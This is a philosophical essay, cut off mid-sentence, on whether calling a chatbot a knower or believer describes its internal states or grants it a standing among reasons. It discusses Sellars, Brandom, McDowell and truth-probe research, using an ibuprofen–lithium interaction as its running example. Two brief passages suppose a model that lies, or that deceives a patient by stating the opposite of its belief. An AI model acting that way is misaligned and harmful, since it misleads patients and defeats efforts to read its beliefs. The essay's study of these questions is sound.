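# Does calling an AI system a knower or believer describe it, or give it a standing among reasons?

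## The question and the distinctions it needs

Philosophers disagree about what people are doing when they say that an AI system knows or believes something. On the descriptive reading, people are reporting a fact about the system, such as what states it contains, how it tends to respond or how often it is right. On the status reading, they are giving the system a standing in the practice of giving and asking for reasons, in which people make, challenge and defend claims. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars (1912–89) drew this contrast for human knowledge in 1956. It now matters for machines because people act on answers from language models, the programs behind chatbots.

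A person taking lithium for bipolar disorder has a headache and asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe. The chatbot replies that they should avoid it unless their doctor agrees, because ibuprofen can raise the level of lithium in the blood. The reply is correct. The NHS's *Cautions with other medicines* lists ibuprofen among the drugs that can change lithium levels. Medsafe (2017), New Zealand's medicines regulator, says that anti-inflammatory painkillers, the class that includes ibuprofen, may raise them, and advises regular blood tests for patients who need both. DDInter's *Interaction between Ibuprofen and Lithium carbonate*, an entry in a database of drug interactions, rates the combination "major". These painkillers are thought to reduce blood flow through the kidneys, which then clear less lithium. This can be dangerous because lithium becomes toxic at levels not far above the useful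 ones.

To find out whether a chatbot knows that ibuprofen can raise lithium levels, an engineer might look for a state inside the system that carries the information, or ask it the question a thousand times in different wordings and count the correct replies. A patient is more likely to ask why, or whether the warning covers Advil Cold and Flu. It does, because the product contains ibuprofen, as the American mental health organisation NAMI points out. Anyone who warns a patient off ibuprofen is answerable for that consequence too, even if they never thought of the product. Philosophers in Sellars's tradition call this a commitment. They call the speaker's right to make the claim an entitlement, which could come from a reliable source or from an explanation of how ibuprofen affects the kidneys. NAMI also suggests sulindac, a drug of the same class, as an alternative painkiller, so a speaker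 who had ruled out the whole class would have to defend that claim or withdraw it.

### Sellars's sentence

In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956; reprinted in part as *Does Empirical Knowledge Have a Foundation?*), Sellars asked when someone who looks at a green thing and says "This is green" expresses knowledge. He wrote in section 36 that when we call a state one of knowing, we are not giving an "empirical description" of it; "we are placing it in the logical space of reasons", which he described as the space of justifying what one says and being able to justify it.

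An empirical description is a claim about how something is or behaves that we can check by observation and measurement. Examples are that a patient's lithium level has doubled since Monday, or that a certain person says "green" in front of green things nineteen times out of twenty. The space of reasons is the set of relations in which one claim supports another, counts against it or calls for its defence. These relations differ from causes, because a knock on the head can cause a belief about lithium without being a reason for it. For Sellars, to say that a pharmacist knows about a drug interaction is to credit her with a claim that she can back up. John McDowell (2018), in *Sellars and the Space of Reasons*, explains knowing as being in a position to state something with a certain sort of entitlement, whether or not one ever states it.

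Philosophers disagree about how sharp the contrast is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars*, Sellars held that prescribing differs from describing and that human activity cannot do without prescribing. This suggests that placing someone in the space of reasons differs from describing them. McDowell finds the phrase "empirical description" "perhaps infelicitous", because the fact that someone knows something is still a fact. The status reading is compatible with either view.

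### Knowing and believing

To believe something is to take it to be true. On the traditional account, knowledge is justified true belief. Nobody can know that ibuprofen lowers lithium levels, because it does not, and a patient who merely guesses that it raises them does not know it either, because the guess lacks justification. In a later lecture, *Epistemic Principles*, Sellars called the traditional account "essentially sound" and took justification to mean having good reasons for believing a thing rather than its contradictory. He knew of the counterexamples that followed a paper by Edmund Gettier. In these, a person has good reasons for a belief that is true only by luck, as when someone reads the right time off a stopped clock. Sellars assumed that a careful formulation could deal with them.

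Reliabilists deny that a knower needs reasons. They hold that a true belief can be knowledge when it was produced by a process that usually yields truths. As Mitani explains the view in *Locating the Space of Reasons*, this holds even if the believer cannot cite a justification. A chatbot that had beliefs and an excellent record on drug interactions, but could not defend its answers, would meet the reliabilist's condition but not Sellars's.

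Sellars's sentence, however, mentions knowing but not belief, and earlier in the same discussion he took care to write of "knowledge (not belief or conviction, but knowledge)". One could therefore accept the sentence and still hold that belief is simply a state of a system that can be described. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* approaches belief this way, through a model's internal representations and its dispositions to act. A model could have both without anyone holding it to what it says.

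Some of Sellars's best-known readers would resist the split. McDowell observes that Sellars applies the same vocabulary to a thing's looking red to someone and to a person's thinking of a celestial city, neither of which is a case of knowing. He concludes that the remark about the space of reasons applies to thought in general. People make sense of a belief, like an action, by showing what made it reasonable given the person's other beliefs and desires, and physics has no explanations of this kind. Robert Brandom, in *FEE Introduction*, traces to Kant the idea that judgments are commitments for which the person judging always owes reasons. On these views, a believer stands in the space of reasons before any question of knowledge comes up.

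Knowledge and belief thus each admit both readings, and the chatbot's case looks different under each combination.

| | Belief on the descriptive reading | Belief on the status reading |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge on the descriptive reading | The chatbot knows if it has a state or disposition that amounts to believing that ibuprofen raises lithium levels, and a reliable process produced it. Tests on the system can settle the matter. | The chatbot must first count as a party whom others can hold to the claim. After that, its record of accuracy decides whether it knows. |
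| Knowledge on the status reading | The chatbot may believe the claim simply because of the states it is in, but it knows only if it also has the standing to back the claim up. | To say that the chatbot believes this is to hold it to the claim. To say that it knows is to add that the claim is true and that the chatbot has a right to it. |

A status reading of knowledge is compatible with a descriptive reading of belief. On this view, the chatbot has the state of belief, and whether it also has the standing of a knower is a further question. This combination is also closest to the wording of Sellars's sentence. It is harder to combine a descriptive reading of knowledge with a status reading of belief. If knowledge includes belief, and belief is a standing, then only what knowledge adds to belief, such as reliability, can be descriptive.

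None of the four combinations settles whether the chatbot is a knower. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) applies a status test, which distinguishes participants in norms from things people use within their norms, and concludes that language models are not knowers. Someone could accept the test but reject the conclusion by arguing that a chatbot participates in norms when it defends and corrects its answers. Someone who prefers the descriptive reading could also argue that the chatbot knows nothing about lithium because its answer changes with the wording of the question.

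### How the answer comes about

A language model is a neural network, a very large calculation whose results depend on stored numbers called weights. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes two stages of training. In pretraining, the network processes a body of text, often trillions of words long, and at each point computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word). An algorithm then adjusts the weights to reduce the error in these predictions. The resulting model is good at continuing text but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on sample conversations, on human or automated ratings of its replies, and on tasks with checkable answers.

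The weights stay fixed while the network answers the patient's question. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and revises that list over many layers, drawing in information from earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. These temporary numbers are the activations. The network uses the last of them to compute probabilities for the next token. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete.

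Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, illustrate the process with the words "Michael Jordan plays". Attention carries information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", where the network combines the two and retrieves an associated feature, playing basketball, from its weights. Attention then carries that feature to the final position, where "basketball" becomes the likely next word. A reply about ibuprofen and lithium presumably draws on the weights in a comparable way. The weights hold what the system retains from training, while the activations hold what it computes about this particular question. Researchers who look for beliefs inside a model mostly examine the activations.

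Some people infer from all this that the chatbot knows nothing because it only predicts words. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy. People who commit it mistake the objective that shaped a system for a full account of what the system does, and they overlook post-training. It is just as unsafe to infer from a right answer that the model knows something. Its training text may have contained nearly the same question, and it may then answer wrongly when the wording changes.

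### Model, persona or product

The word "chatbot" can refer to several things, and "it knows about lithium" could be about any of them. One is the model, the architecture with its weights, which serves many conversations at once and learns from none of them while they run. Another is the assistant persona, the character whose voice the replies use. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an account on which pretraining teaches a model a whole distribution of characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. The word can also refer to the deployed product, which the patient opens on a phone. The product may combine more than one model with the company's standing instructions, a search tool and a database of medicines.

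A model, the character it plays and the product built on it can differ in what they know or believe. If a user asks the model to play a quack who recommends ibuprofen to everybody, its replies about taking ibuprofen with lithium become false, though its weights haven't changed. It is natural to say that the model still has the information that the drugs interact, but that the quack does not believe it. If the product looks up the interaction in a database, its answer may be reliable even though the model alone would have got it wrong.

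David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that people talk to virtual entities, each tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. He credits these entities with "quasi-beliefs". Beckmann and Butlin set out his reasons. The model is an abstract function, and its behaviour varies so widely between contexts that no coherent set of beliefs fits it. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because a provider may send successive turns of one conversation to servers in different states, and a single chip handles many conversations in parallel. The remaining candidates are the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in one conversation, and the thread, which is a chain of such instances. Chalmers prefers the thread because a product may switch models during a conversation.

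Beckmann and Butlin defend the virtual instance and two candidates that they build around personas. The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects every candidate that lasts through a conversation. In his view, only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step to the next, which is too little to make a single mind. Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention carries far more between steps. In Llama 3 70B, a model much smaller than the leading ones, the prediction made at the 101st token draws on 64,000 links to the hundred tokens before it, each carrying a signal of 128 numbers. The reply establishes a rich causal connection between the steps, but it is weaker as a point about information because the network computes all those numbers from the transcript and the weights.

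Some experimental evidence suggests that it matters whether we attribute a belief to a base model or to one instance of it. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, let a model reason about a case for a while, then split the run into branches and asked for the model's beliefs independently in each. They found that the beliefs changed meaningfully during the reasoning, so an instance's beliefs can differ from the base model's. Their tasks called for estimates under uncertainty, such as whether a patient has kidney disease. Beliefs about a well-documented drug interaction should shift less.

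All these proposals look for the thing whose apparent beliefs are coherent, which suits the descriptive reading. The status reading requires something that others can challenge and hold to what it says. Within one conversation, the thread is a plausible candidate, since the patient can ask it for reasons and it can take back a mistake. But a correction there doesn't change the model's weights, so the next patient may get the same mistake. The company that runs the product can change the model, and an injured patient can complain to the company. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), which applies Brandom's ideas to chatbots, places all the responsibility with people, who decide whether an output counts as a reason and answer for the consequences of accepting it. If that is right, the model could contain the information about lithium while the standing to vouch for it belongs to the company, or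 to a pharmacist who checks the answer and passes it on.

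## What it means to place a speaker in the space of reasons

Sellars made his remark about the space of reasons in an argument about simple reports such as "This is green". A person who says this of a leaf has not inferred it from anything, yet other people will rely on it, and Sellars wanted to explain where its authority comes from. Traditional empiricists thought that a person could know such a thing just by looking, without knowing anything else, and that knowledge of this kind is the final test of every other factual claim. Sellars called this view a form of the "Myth of the Given".

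### Sellars's argument about observation

Sellars started from the condition that a statement expresses knowledge only if it is credible and its credibility has something to do with how the speaker came to make it. A person who calls a leaf green because a coin came up heads may be right, but the coin gives nobody a reason to believe them. Unlike "2 + 2 = 4", which is credible whoever says it, "This is green" is credible only in the right circumstances, so Sellars had to explain how circumstances could give a statement authority.

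One answer Sellars considered is that the speaker is following the rules for the words "this", "is" and "green". In a loose sense, anything regular follows a rule, even thunder after lightning, but in the strict sense people follow a rule only when they act because they believe the circumstances call for that action. A speaker who followed the rule for "green" in this strict sense would have to be aware that the leaf was green before saying so, and that awareness would have to be justified without relying on anything else. Sellars compared it to the tortoise that holds up the elephant on which everything else rests, and he saw no reason to think that any awareness could be justified in this way.

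Another answer does not require the prior awareness. On this view, "This is green" expresses knowledge if it comes from a tendency to say those words when, and only when, one is looking at something green in standard conditions, such as good daylight. Sellars linked this to the "thermometer view", which the philosopher H. H. Price had criticised. A working thermometer also tends to show 20 degrees when, and only when, the room is at 20 degrees. Sellars thought the proposal failed as it stood and asked what one would have to add.

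The report "This is green" needs authority, and on this proposal its only authority is that a listener can infer from it that something green is there. A thermometer's reading has the same kind of authority, since we can infer the temperature from it. Sellars then added what he called the decisive hurdle, which is that the speaker must recognise the report's authority. To do so, she must know that her saying "This is green" in standard conditions is a reliable sign of something green. She therefore needs the concept of green, the concept of saying "This is green" and some idea of which conditions are standard, none of which a thermometer has.

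It follows that nobody can know even one fact by observation without also knowing general facts of the form "X is a reliable symptom of Y". Traditional empiricists had assumed instead that people observe particular cases first and learn such generalisations from them.

The obvious objection is that this leads to a regress. A woman who knows by looking that a leaf is green must already know that her reports of green are reliable. Presumably she learned this from earlier occasions when she said "green" and the thing was green. But to know about those occasions by observation, she would already have needed to know that her reports were reliable, and the same problem arises for how she learned that.

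Sellars replied that she only needs to remember now that the things in those earlier cases were green, even if she didn't know it then. As a small child she said "green" in front of leaves out of trained habit, without expressing any knowledge. Once she has the concepts, she can use those occasions as evidence. Sellars wrote the sentence about the space of reasons as part of this reply. He thought the objection rested on a mistake about what we are saying of someone when we say that she knows something. If knowing is a standing that depends on what she can justify today, her evidence can include occasions from before she had that standing.

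The reply stops the regress through time, but it requires a lot of memory, since few adults can recall learning their colours. McDowell thinks Sellars was wrong to suppose that people need inductive evidence of their own reliability at all, and that the rest of the argument survives without this assumption. The reply also leaves a circle, because the woman's knowledge of particular cases both supports her general knowledge and depends on it. Sellars accepted this circle, holding that observation reports support other claims in one "logical dimension" and rest on them in another. He thought empirical knowledge is rational because people can correct it, putting any claim in doubt, "though not all at once".

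Both of Sellars's requirements clearly apply to the chatbot's answer about lithium, even though the answer is not an observation report, since nobody sees a drug interaction the way they see a leaf. A good record would give the answer authority for anyone who knew of the record. To recognise that authority, the chatbot would have to know something about its own reliability, for example that it is usually right about common drugs and less often about rare ones. Printing "I am usually right about this" would not be enough, because someone could train a parrot to say the same.

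### What the parrot lacks

In *Knowledge and the Social Articulation of the Space of Reasons* (1995), Brandom imagines a parrot that reliably squawks "that's red" in front of red things, and asks how it differs from a person who makes the same noise in the same circumstances. He answers that the person can tell what follows from the claim and what would be evidence for it. She knows, for instance, that a red thing is coloured and not green. The parrot lacks this ability, so it does not understand what it is "saying".

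Brandom makes a similar point about two children. A toddler says clearly, "The house is on fire." If his seven-year-old sister said the same words, she would be claiming that the house is on fire, because she knows that the family should get out if it is, and that a kitchen full of smoke would support what she says. The toddler does not know what he would be making himself responsible for, so he has not made a claim.

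On this account, the parrot doesn't know that the thing is red because it doesn't even believe it. Brandom holds that believing something involves understanding it. This is also his reply to reliabilists, since a reliable process can't turn a belief into knowledge if there is no belief. McDowell points out that when Sellars introduces his second requirement, he takes it for granted that speakers understand their reports and asks what makes those reports knowledge. Someone can understand "That's red" without knowing how good she is at telling colours. Similarly, a chatbot might draw all the right conclusions from its claim about lithium but judge poorly how far to trust that claim.

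An animal running from a predator is a harder case than a parrot repeating words. Running makes sense given what the animal wants and has noticed, and people explain its behaviour in those terms. McDowell accepts such explanations, but he says the animal does not respond to the danger *as* a reason, because it cannot step back and ask whether the danger is a good reason to run. He thinks language makes this stepping back possible. Here he follows Sellars, who held that all awareness of facts depends on language, a thesis Sellars called psychological nominalism.

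McDowell nevertheless allows that animals without language know things, in a sense that falls outside Sellars's remark. Brandom calls such talk loose and suggests writing "knowledge*" for the animal's state, which has in common with real knowledge only what the parrot has in common with a person who reports on red things. It is unclear whether a chatbot would have even the lesser kind of knowledge that McDowell allows. Animals have it because they have goals and notice what is around them. A chatbot produces language fluently, but people doubt that it has goals or awareness.

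### Keeping score

Brandom builds his account of meaning on the practice in which the seven-year-old takes part and the toddler does not. He is an inferentialist, which means that he explains what a claim means by what follows from it, what supports it and what it rules out. MacFarlane (2009), in *Pragmatism and Inferentialism*, describes the practice as a game in which every player keeps a score for every other. In the simplest version, the score is a list of the claims to which a player is committed, with a star beside those to which the player is also entitled. Scorekeepers update their lists by using three relations between claims:

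- Two claims are incompatible if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other.
- An inference preserves commitment if anyone committed to the premises counts as committed to the conclusion.
- An inference preserves entitlement if anyone entitled to the premises counts as entitled to the conclusion, unless something else defeats it. A patient's steady lithium levels over the past year entitle her doctor to expect a steady level next month, but not if the doctor also accepts that she has started taking ibuprofen every day.

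Suppose that a chatbot can play this game and that a pharmacist is keeping its score. When it says that ibuprofen can raise lithium levels, she adds that claim to its list of commitments. She also adds that Advil Cold and Flu can raise them, because she knows the product contains ibuprofen. The chatbot acknowledged the first commitment by making the claim, but the second only follows from what it said. A scorekeeper who did not know the product's ingredients would leave the second off the list.

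At first the pharmacist stars the claim about ibuprofen, because players are entitled by default to what they assert. If the patient reasonably challenges it, she removes the star. The chatbot can get it back by deferring to someone else, such as Medsafe, or by making a supporting claim about the effect on the kidneys. If the chatbot later tells the patient that nothing in Advil Cold and Flu affects lithium, the pharmacist lists this too, but it is incompatible with what is already on her list, so she stars neither claim. If the chatbot takes back the remark about Advil Cold and Flu, she deletes it along with anything that followed from it, and she can star the ibuprofen warning again.

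MacFarlane objects that these are rules for keeping score and do not tell anyone how to reason. A person who notices that her claim has an absurd consequence may do better to drop the claim than to accept the consequence. He adds that the score does not record why a player said anything. In his example, Tom says that an apple is ripe. If challenged, he can defend himself by saying that it is a red Winesap, even if this had nothing to do with why he thought it was ripe and he does not regard it as evidence.

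The explanation about the kidneys restores the chatbot's entitlement to its lithium warning even if it played no part in producing the warning. That may not matter to a patient who wants to know whether the warning is sound, but a researcher learns very little from the exchange about whether the model worked out the warning from facts about the kidneys.

Other critics doubt that commitment and entitlement are as clear as Brandom needs them to be. He compares them to obligation and permission, but Laurier (2009), in *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, argues that the comparison cannot be right and that commitment may not be a normative notion at all. If he is right about commitment, the first column of the pharmacist's score might consist only of facts about what the chatbot has said and what follows from it, and the contrast between the two readings would be weaker than Brandom supposes.

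### Calling someone a knower

Brandom explains knowledge by asking what one person does when she says that another person knows something. He keeps the traditional idea of knowledge as justified true belief and matches each part to something she does. She attributes a commitment to the other person by saying that he believes it, attributes an entitlement to that commitment by saying that his belief is justified, and takes on the same commitment herself by saying that it is true.

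He illustrates the last part with a man in a dark room who seems to see a candle ten feet in front of him. An onlooker knows there is a mirror five feet away and no candle behind it. She can agree that the man is committed to the claim that a candle is there, and even that he is entitled to it. But she will not say he knows it, because she is not willing to make the claim herself.

A pharmacist who tells a patient "The chatbot knows about that interaction" would also be doing all three things. She holds the chatbot to the claim that ibuprofen can raise lithium levels and to whatever follows from it. On Brandom's account of understanding, she also supposes that the chatbot has at least a rough mastery of what follows. If she treated its reply like a printed leaflet, she would attribute the commitment to the publisher. The rest of her remark depends on whether a language model can hold a commitment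 at all, which is a large question.

She also treats the chatbot as entitled to the claim. She may do so because it explained what happens in the kidneys, or because she has checked several hundred of its answers and found them right. In the second case, she accepts an inference: if this chatbot reports an interaction between two common drugs, there probably is one. For Brandom, treating someone as reliable always means accepting an inference of this sort, from what they say to what one is prepared to say oneself. If the chatbot had warned against ibuprofen when the question was worded one way and recommended it when the question was worded another way, she could agree with the warning and still deny that the chatbot was entitled to it.

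Finally, she endorses the claim herself, which does not credit the chatbot with anything further. Her endorsement makes a difference in cases like that of the candle. Suppose a manufacturer has just removed ibuprofen from a cold remedy, and the chatbot, relying on last month's official list of ingredients, says the remedy contains it. A pharmacist who has heard about the change could regard the chatbot as committed to the claim and fully entitled to it, but she would not say that it knows, because she does not endorse the claim herself.

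Two people could therefore agree about everything the chatbot has said and done but disagree about whether it knows, because they disagree about lithium. The same is true on any view that requires knowledge to be true, including reliabilism. Brandom also doesn't let the community decide what is true. He says that he gives it no privilege over individuals, and that by comparing and correcting one another's commitments, people come to treat those commitments as views of a world that does not depend on any of them.

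### Belief as commitment and belief as disposition

The first part of Brandom's account is that to believe something is to commit oneself to it. On a more familiar view, a belief is a disposition to say certain things, draw certain conclusions and act accordingly.

Whether belief is a disposition or a commitment matters when people fail to act on what their claims imply. Suppose a pharmacist says that patients on lithium should avoid ibuprofen, and knows that Advil Cold and Flu contains it. On a busy afternoon she recommends the product to a man who has just told her that he takes lithium. If belief is a disposition, her behaviour is evidence that she did not believe the product was risky for him. If belief is a commitment, she was already committed to its being risky, so her recommendation conflicts with her own position, and a colleague could show her the conflict using only what she already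 knows.

The dispositional view is better at predicting what she will recommend to the next customer, which nobody can work out from her commitments. Her commitments also include every consequence of what she accepts, even those nobody has worked out, and it would be odd to say that anyone who accepts the axioms of arithmetic believes all the theorems. Brandom can reserve the ordinary word "believes" for the commitments a person acknowledges. But it is hard to explain what acknowledging a commitment is without mentioning what the person is disposed to say and do, so this reply seems to rely on dispositions too.

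The commitment view is better at explaining error. A list of the pharmacist's tendencies would include her tendency to recommend the wrong product on busy afternoons as just one more item. To call it a mistake, we need something she was supposed to live up to.

A chatbot that answers yes to one wording of a question and no to another would have mixed dispositions, and perhaps no belief on the matter. If it can hold commitments, it has taken on two incompatible ones and is entitled to neither. Describing its dispositions suits someone who wants to predict its next answer. A patient who has received both answers has more use for an account of its commitments, which explains why the chatbot owes a correction.

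### McDowell against Brandom

Brandom wrote his 1995 paper as a comment on McDowell's "Knowledge and the Internal" and offered his account as a friendly amendment, which McDowell rejected. They disagree about whether one person can supply part of what makes another a knower.

McDowell's paper attacked what he called a hybrid view of knowledge, on which a person can ensure by her own efforts that her belief is justified, but its truth depends on the world. *McDowell and reason externalism* sets out his two main complaints. First, reasons are supposed to make our methods of forming beliefs reliable, but a method's reliability also depends on the world, so no one could establish it with reasons that were independent of the world. Second, if a belief can be equally well justified whether or not it is true, its truth looks accidental, yet the point of calling it knowledge was to say that its truth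 is not an accident.

Brandom agreed that the hybrid view fails, and he blamed its failure on considering thinkers one at a time. In his account, the knower has the entitlement and the person who calls her a knower supplies the endorsement. This looks to McDowell like the hybrid view again, with its parts divided between two people. The man in front of the mirror could have the same entitlement as a man in front of a real candle, and the difference would lie in what an onlooker is willing to say. McDowell holds that the man in front of the real candle is better placed from the start, because he sees that there is a candle, and nobody can see that there is a candle where there is none. He needs some luck to be in that position, but once he is in it, he has knowledge without any further luck.

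McDowell's view keeps truth and justification together, but it implies that the deceived man has a weaker justification even though he cannot tell the difference. Brandom can say more simply that the man was entitled to his belief and that it was false. The lithium answer fits Brandom's account more easily, since it is hard to say what would play the part of seeing. The closest equivalent may be learning about the interaction from someone who knows about it.

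They also disagree about Sellars's requirement that speakers recognise their own authority, which Brandom calls excessive. He thinks that once a person can make claims, she can be entitled to one because she is reliable, even if she cannot cite her reliability as a reason. He asks instead that the person who calls her a knower be able to cite it. According to McDowell, Brandom also fears that Sellars's requirement would turn observation into inference. People would have to infer that a book is red from their inclination to call it red and their reliability about such things, which nobody does when they can see the book.

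McDowell replies that one piece of knowledge can support another without serving as a premise for it. A woman who says that something is green may add, "This is a good light for telling colours." Her remark helps show that she is entitled to her claim, but she did not infer the colour from the quality of the light. Her knowledge that she can tell green things when she sees them supports the claim in the same way. This kind of support is the second of Sellars's two "logical dimensions", and McDowell accuses Brandom of recognising only the first.

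McDowell is right about what Sellars meant. Sellars said at the start of his discussion that he would attack the idea that knowledge which presupposes other knowledge must be inferential, so his requirement does not contradict the rest of his view. But the requirement may still be too strong. A woman who always spots a lighted candle, but has never thought about her reliability, seems to know when there is one in front of her. McDowell could say that she has another kind of knowledge, as he says of animals, but this seems a strange thing to say about an adult who can talk.

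Brandom and McDowell would judge the chatbot differently. Suppose it can make claims, and a pharmacist's notebook shows that it is almost always right about drug interactions. For Brandom, the notebook can entitle the chatbot to its answer about lithium, even if the chatbot has no information about its own track record. For McDowell, a speaker whose knowledge belongs in the space of reasons must be aware of her own entitlement, so the notebook would give the pharmacist a reason to trust the answer without making the chatbot a knower in that sense.

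### The story of Jones

Sellars thought that talk about the mind was more than a matter of standing. Later in the same essay he told a story, summarised by McDowell, about our imaginary ancestors. He called them "Rylean" after Gilbert Ryle, a philosopher who explained much of the mind in terms of dispositions to behave. They have a rich language for public objects and can discuss what one another's words mean, but they cannot talk about inner events. Then one of them, Jones, tries to explain what people do with a theory that their behaviour comes from inner episodes, which he calls thoughts.

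Scientists often model the things they posit on something familiar, as when they treat the molecules of a gas as tiny balls. Jones models thoughts on speech. Just as someone can say that a leaf is green, they can have an inner episode with that content. Sellars claimed that we understand what a thought is by extending our idea of saying something. He did not mean that people hear words in their heads when they think.

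Tripodi's *Revisiting the Myth of Jones* restates the story as a conditional argument. If people who could already discuss the meanings of words learned Jones's theory and had suitable training, they would acquire the concept of a thought. The ancestors were already thinking before Jones came along, and his theory gave them the concept. With practice they could report their own thoughts without first observing their own behaviour. The argument depends on people being able to understand talk about meaning before they had any concept of thought. If they could not, they must already have had the concept that Jones was supposed to teach them.

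*The Myth of Jones and the Mirror of Nature* (Garfield, 1989) calls Jones the "great apocryphal forebear of cognitive science". In the story, a theorist posits thoughts to explain behaviour, and later investigators can find out more about them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars: Philosophy of Mind* describes Sellars's theory of thinking as an early form of functionalism, the view that something is a mental state because of what it does, not what it is made of. On this account, saying that something has a thought can still describe it.

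Sellars thought that description has limits. Jones bases his account of the content of thoughts on the content of speech, and people use speech to justify and challenge what they say. Sellars also held that facts about knowing can't be analysed "without remainder" into facts of other kinds, and he compared trying to do so to the mistake of defining moral goodness in purely natural terms. An investigator could therefore learn a lot about someone's thoughts and still have to ask whether they amounted to knowledge.

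A modern Jones might explain some of a chatbot's intelligible sentences by supposing that inner episodes with contents such as "ibuprofen raises lithium levels" lie behind them. Someone who doubts that the chatbot's replies are claims will also doubt that they can serve as a model for its thoughts. But Jones had only behaviour to go on, whereas an engineer can record the chatbot's activations while it answers a question about the two drugs and test whether anything in them functions as a belief.

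## Belief as a state inside the model

On the descriptive reading, a belief is an internal state that has content and plays a certain part in producing what the system says and does. A pharmacist who believes that ibuprofen can raise lithium levels is in a state with that content, and the state helps explain why she warns patients and reads the labels of cold remedies. A language model would share her belief if some state of its network had the same content and shaped its answers in a similar way.

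We usually work out what people believe from their words and actions. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, recommend looking inside a language model instead. An economist can find out how likely someone thinks rain is by offering her bets on it, but a model has no use for the winnings. However, an engineer can read every number in a network, change some of them and ask the same question again, which nobody can do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein also thought that models did too little for their behaviour to reveal stable beliefs. That reason is weaker now that researchers test what models believe by having them write code and web pages, but the ability to read and change a network's numbers is still a reason to look inside.

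### Decoding, representing and believing

People sometimes conclude that a model believes something when they have shown only that they can decode the information from the model's state. Decoding requires very little of the system being decoded. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, observe that we can learn about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow, though the snow knows nothing about wildlife. If an engineer can tell from a model's activations whether a sentence about lithium is true, then true and false sentences produce activations that differ in some regular way, but perhaps only because the true sentences contain more familiar combinations of words.

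A state must do more than carry information about something to represent it. Herrmann and Levinstein discuss three tests from Harding, who asked when a language model represents a grammatical property. The state must carry information about the property, the model must use the state for its task, and it must be possible for the state to misrepresent the property. For example, a model will probably predict "are" after the word "People". If researchers edit the activations for "People" from plural to singular and the model then predicts "is", they have evidence that the state represented the word as plural. Tracks in snow fail the second test because the snow doesn't use them for any task.

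A model can also represent a claim without believing it. To write lines for a quack who recommends ibuprofen to everybody, a chatbot needs some representation of the claim that ibuprofen is safe with lithium. People do something similar when they imagine things. In an example from Hofweber and colleagues, someone who falsely believes they are head chef at a French restaurant has made a mistake, while someone who only imagines it has not. Evidence that a model represents a claim about lithium therefore doesn't show whether the model accepts the claim, rejects it or is writing fiction.

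### Four conditions for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein propose that a belief-like state should meet four conditions: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree, and the better it meets them, the more helpful it is to think of the state as a belief.

Accuracy requires the state to be right about most of what the model ought to know. If some pattern of activations marks sentences as true or false, it should mark "Ibuprofen can raise lithium levels" as true, along with other well-documented drug interactions. We attribute beliefs to a model partly to explain why it performs well, and a pattern that was usually wrong could not explain that. The condition still allows some false beliefs. However, researchers can test it only on settled questions, where true claims are usually also easy to verify online and accepted by scientists.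 A pattern that tracked either of those properties instead of truth would also pass.

Coherence concerns how the marks fit together. A pattern that marks the ibuprofen claim as true should mark "Ibuprofen cannot raise lithium levels" as false, and its mark should stay the same when the claim is reworded. Its marks for combined claims, such as "Ibuprofen can raise lithium levels and Advil Cold and Flu contains ibuprofen", should be consistent with its marks for their parts. If the marks come in degrees, the degrees should obey the laws of probability, so if the claim gets 0.9, its denial should get 0.1. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the truth. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent believer will not think it both even and odd. Coherence is not enough by itself, because a pattern that tracked what most Westerners believe could be nearly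 as coherent as one that tracked the truth.

Uniformity requires that the same pattern, read the same way, work across subjects. If high values meant "true" for drug interactions but "false" for the locations of cities, a researcher who turned to a new subject would not know how to read them. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this condition is pragmatic. A model that tracked the truth differently for each subject would still have beliefs in some sense, but nobody could read them off systematically. Better tools might change that. Whether a state counts as belief-like therefore depends partly on what investigators can do with it, so the account does not purely describe the model.

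Finally, the model has to use the pattern as one uses a belief. If a researcher changed only the mark on the ibuprofen claim, from true to false, the chatbot should stop warning the patient and change its answer about Advil Cold and Flu. But the right change depends on what else the model is doing. A chatbot trying to deceive the patient would also do better with a true belief about lithium, but it would say the opposite of what it believed. Herrmann and Levinstein conclude that nobody yet has a comprehensive test of use.

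A pattern can meet the other three conditions and fail this one. Researchers might find a pattern that marks claims about drugs correctly, reverses when they add "not", and works just as well for cities and sums. If they then reversed the pattern and the chatbot's replies stayed the same word for word, the pattern would be useful to the researchers even though the model did not use it. If the model believes that ibuprofen raises lithium levels, some other state must be responsible.

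### How to train a truth probe

The simplest way to measure a model's belief would be to ask. Hofweber and colleagues define a model's credence in a claim p, meaning how strongly it believes p, from the probabilities of its possible replies to "Is it the case that p?":

credence(p) = assent(p) / (assent(p) + dissent(p))

Here assent(p) is the total probability of replies such as "yes" and "indeed", and dissent(p) is the total for replies such as "no". If a chatbot gives 0.72 to assent, 0.08 to dissent and 0.20 to evasions such as "Ask your doctor", its credence is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.08), or 0.9. The paper acknowledges that this measures only the beliefs a model reveals and would be unreliable for a model that could lie.

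Researchers hope to avoid that problem with a truth probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input, not the text. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) ran several sets of statements through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model with 32 layers. The simplest set contained 1,594 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true. At each layer, they recorded the 4,096 activations at the final full stop, where attention can have gathered information from the whole sentence, and trained a separate probe on them.

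The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

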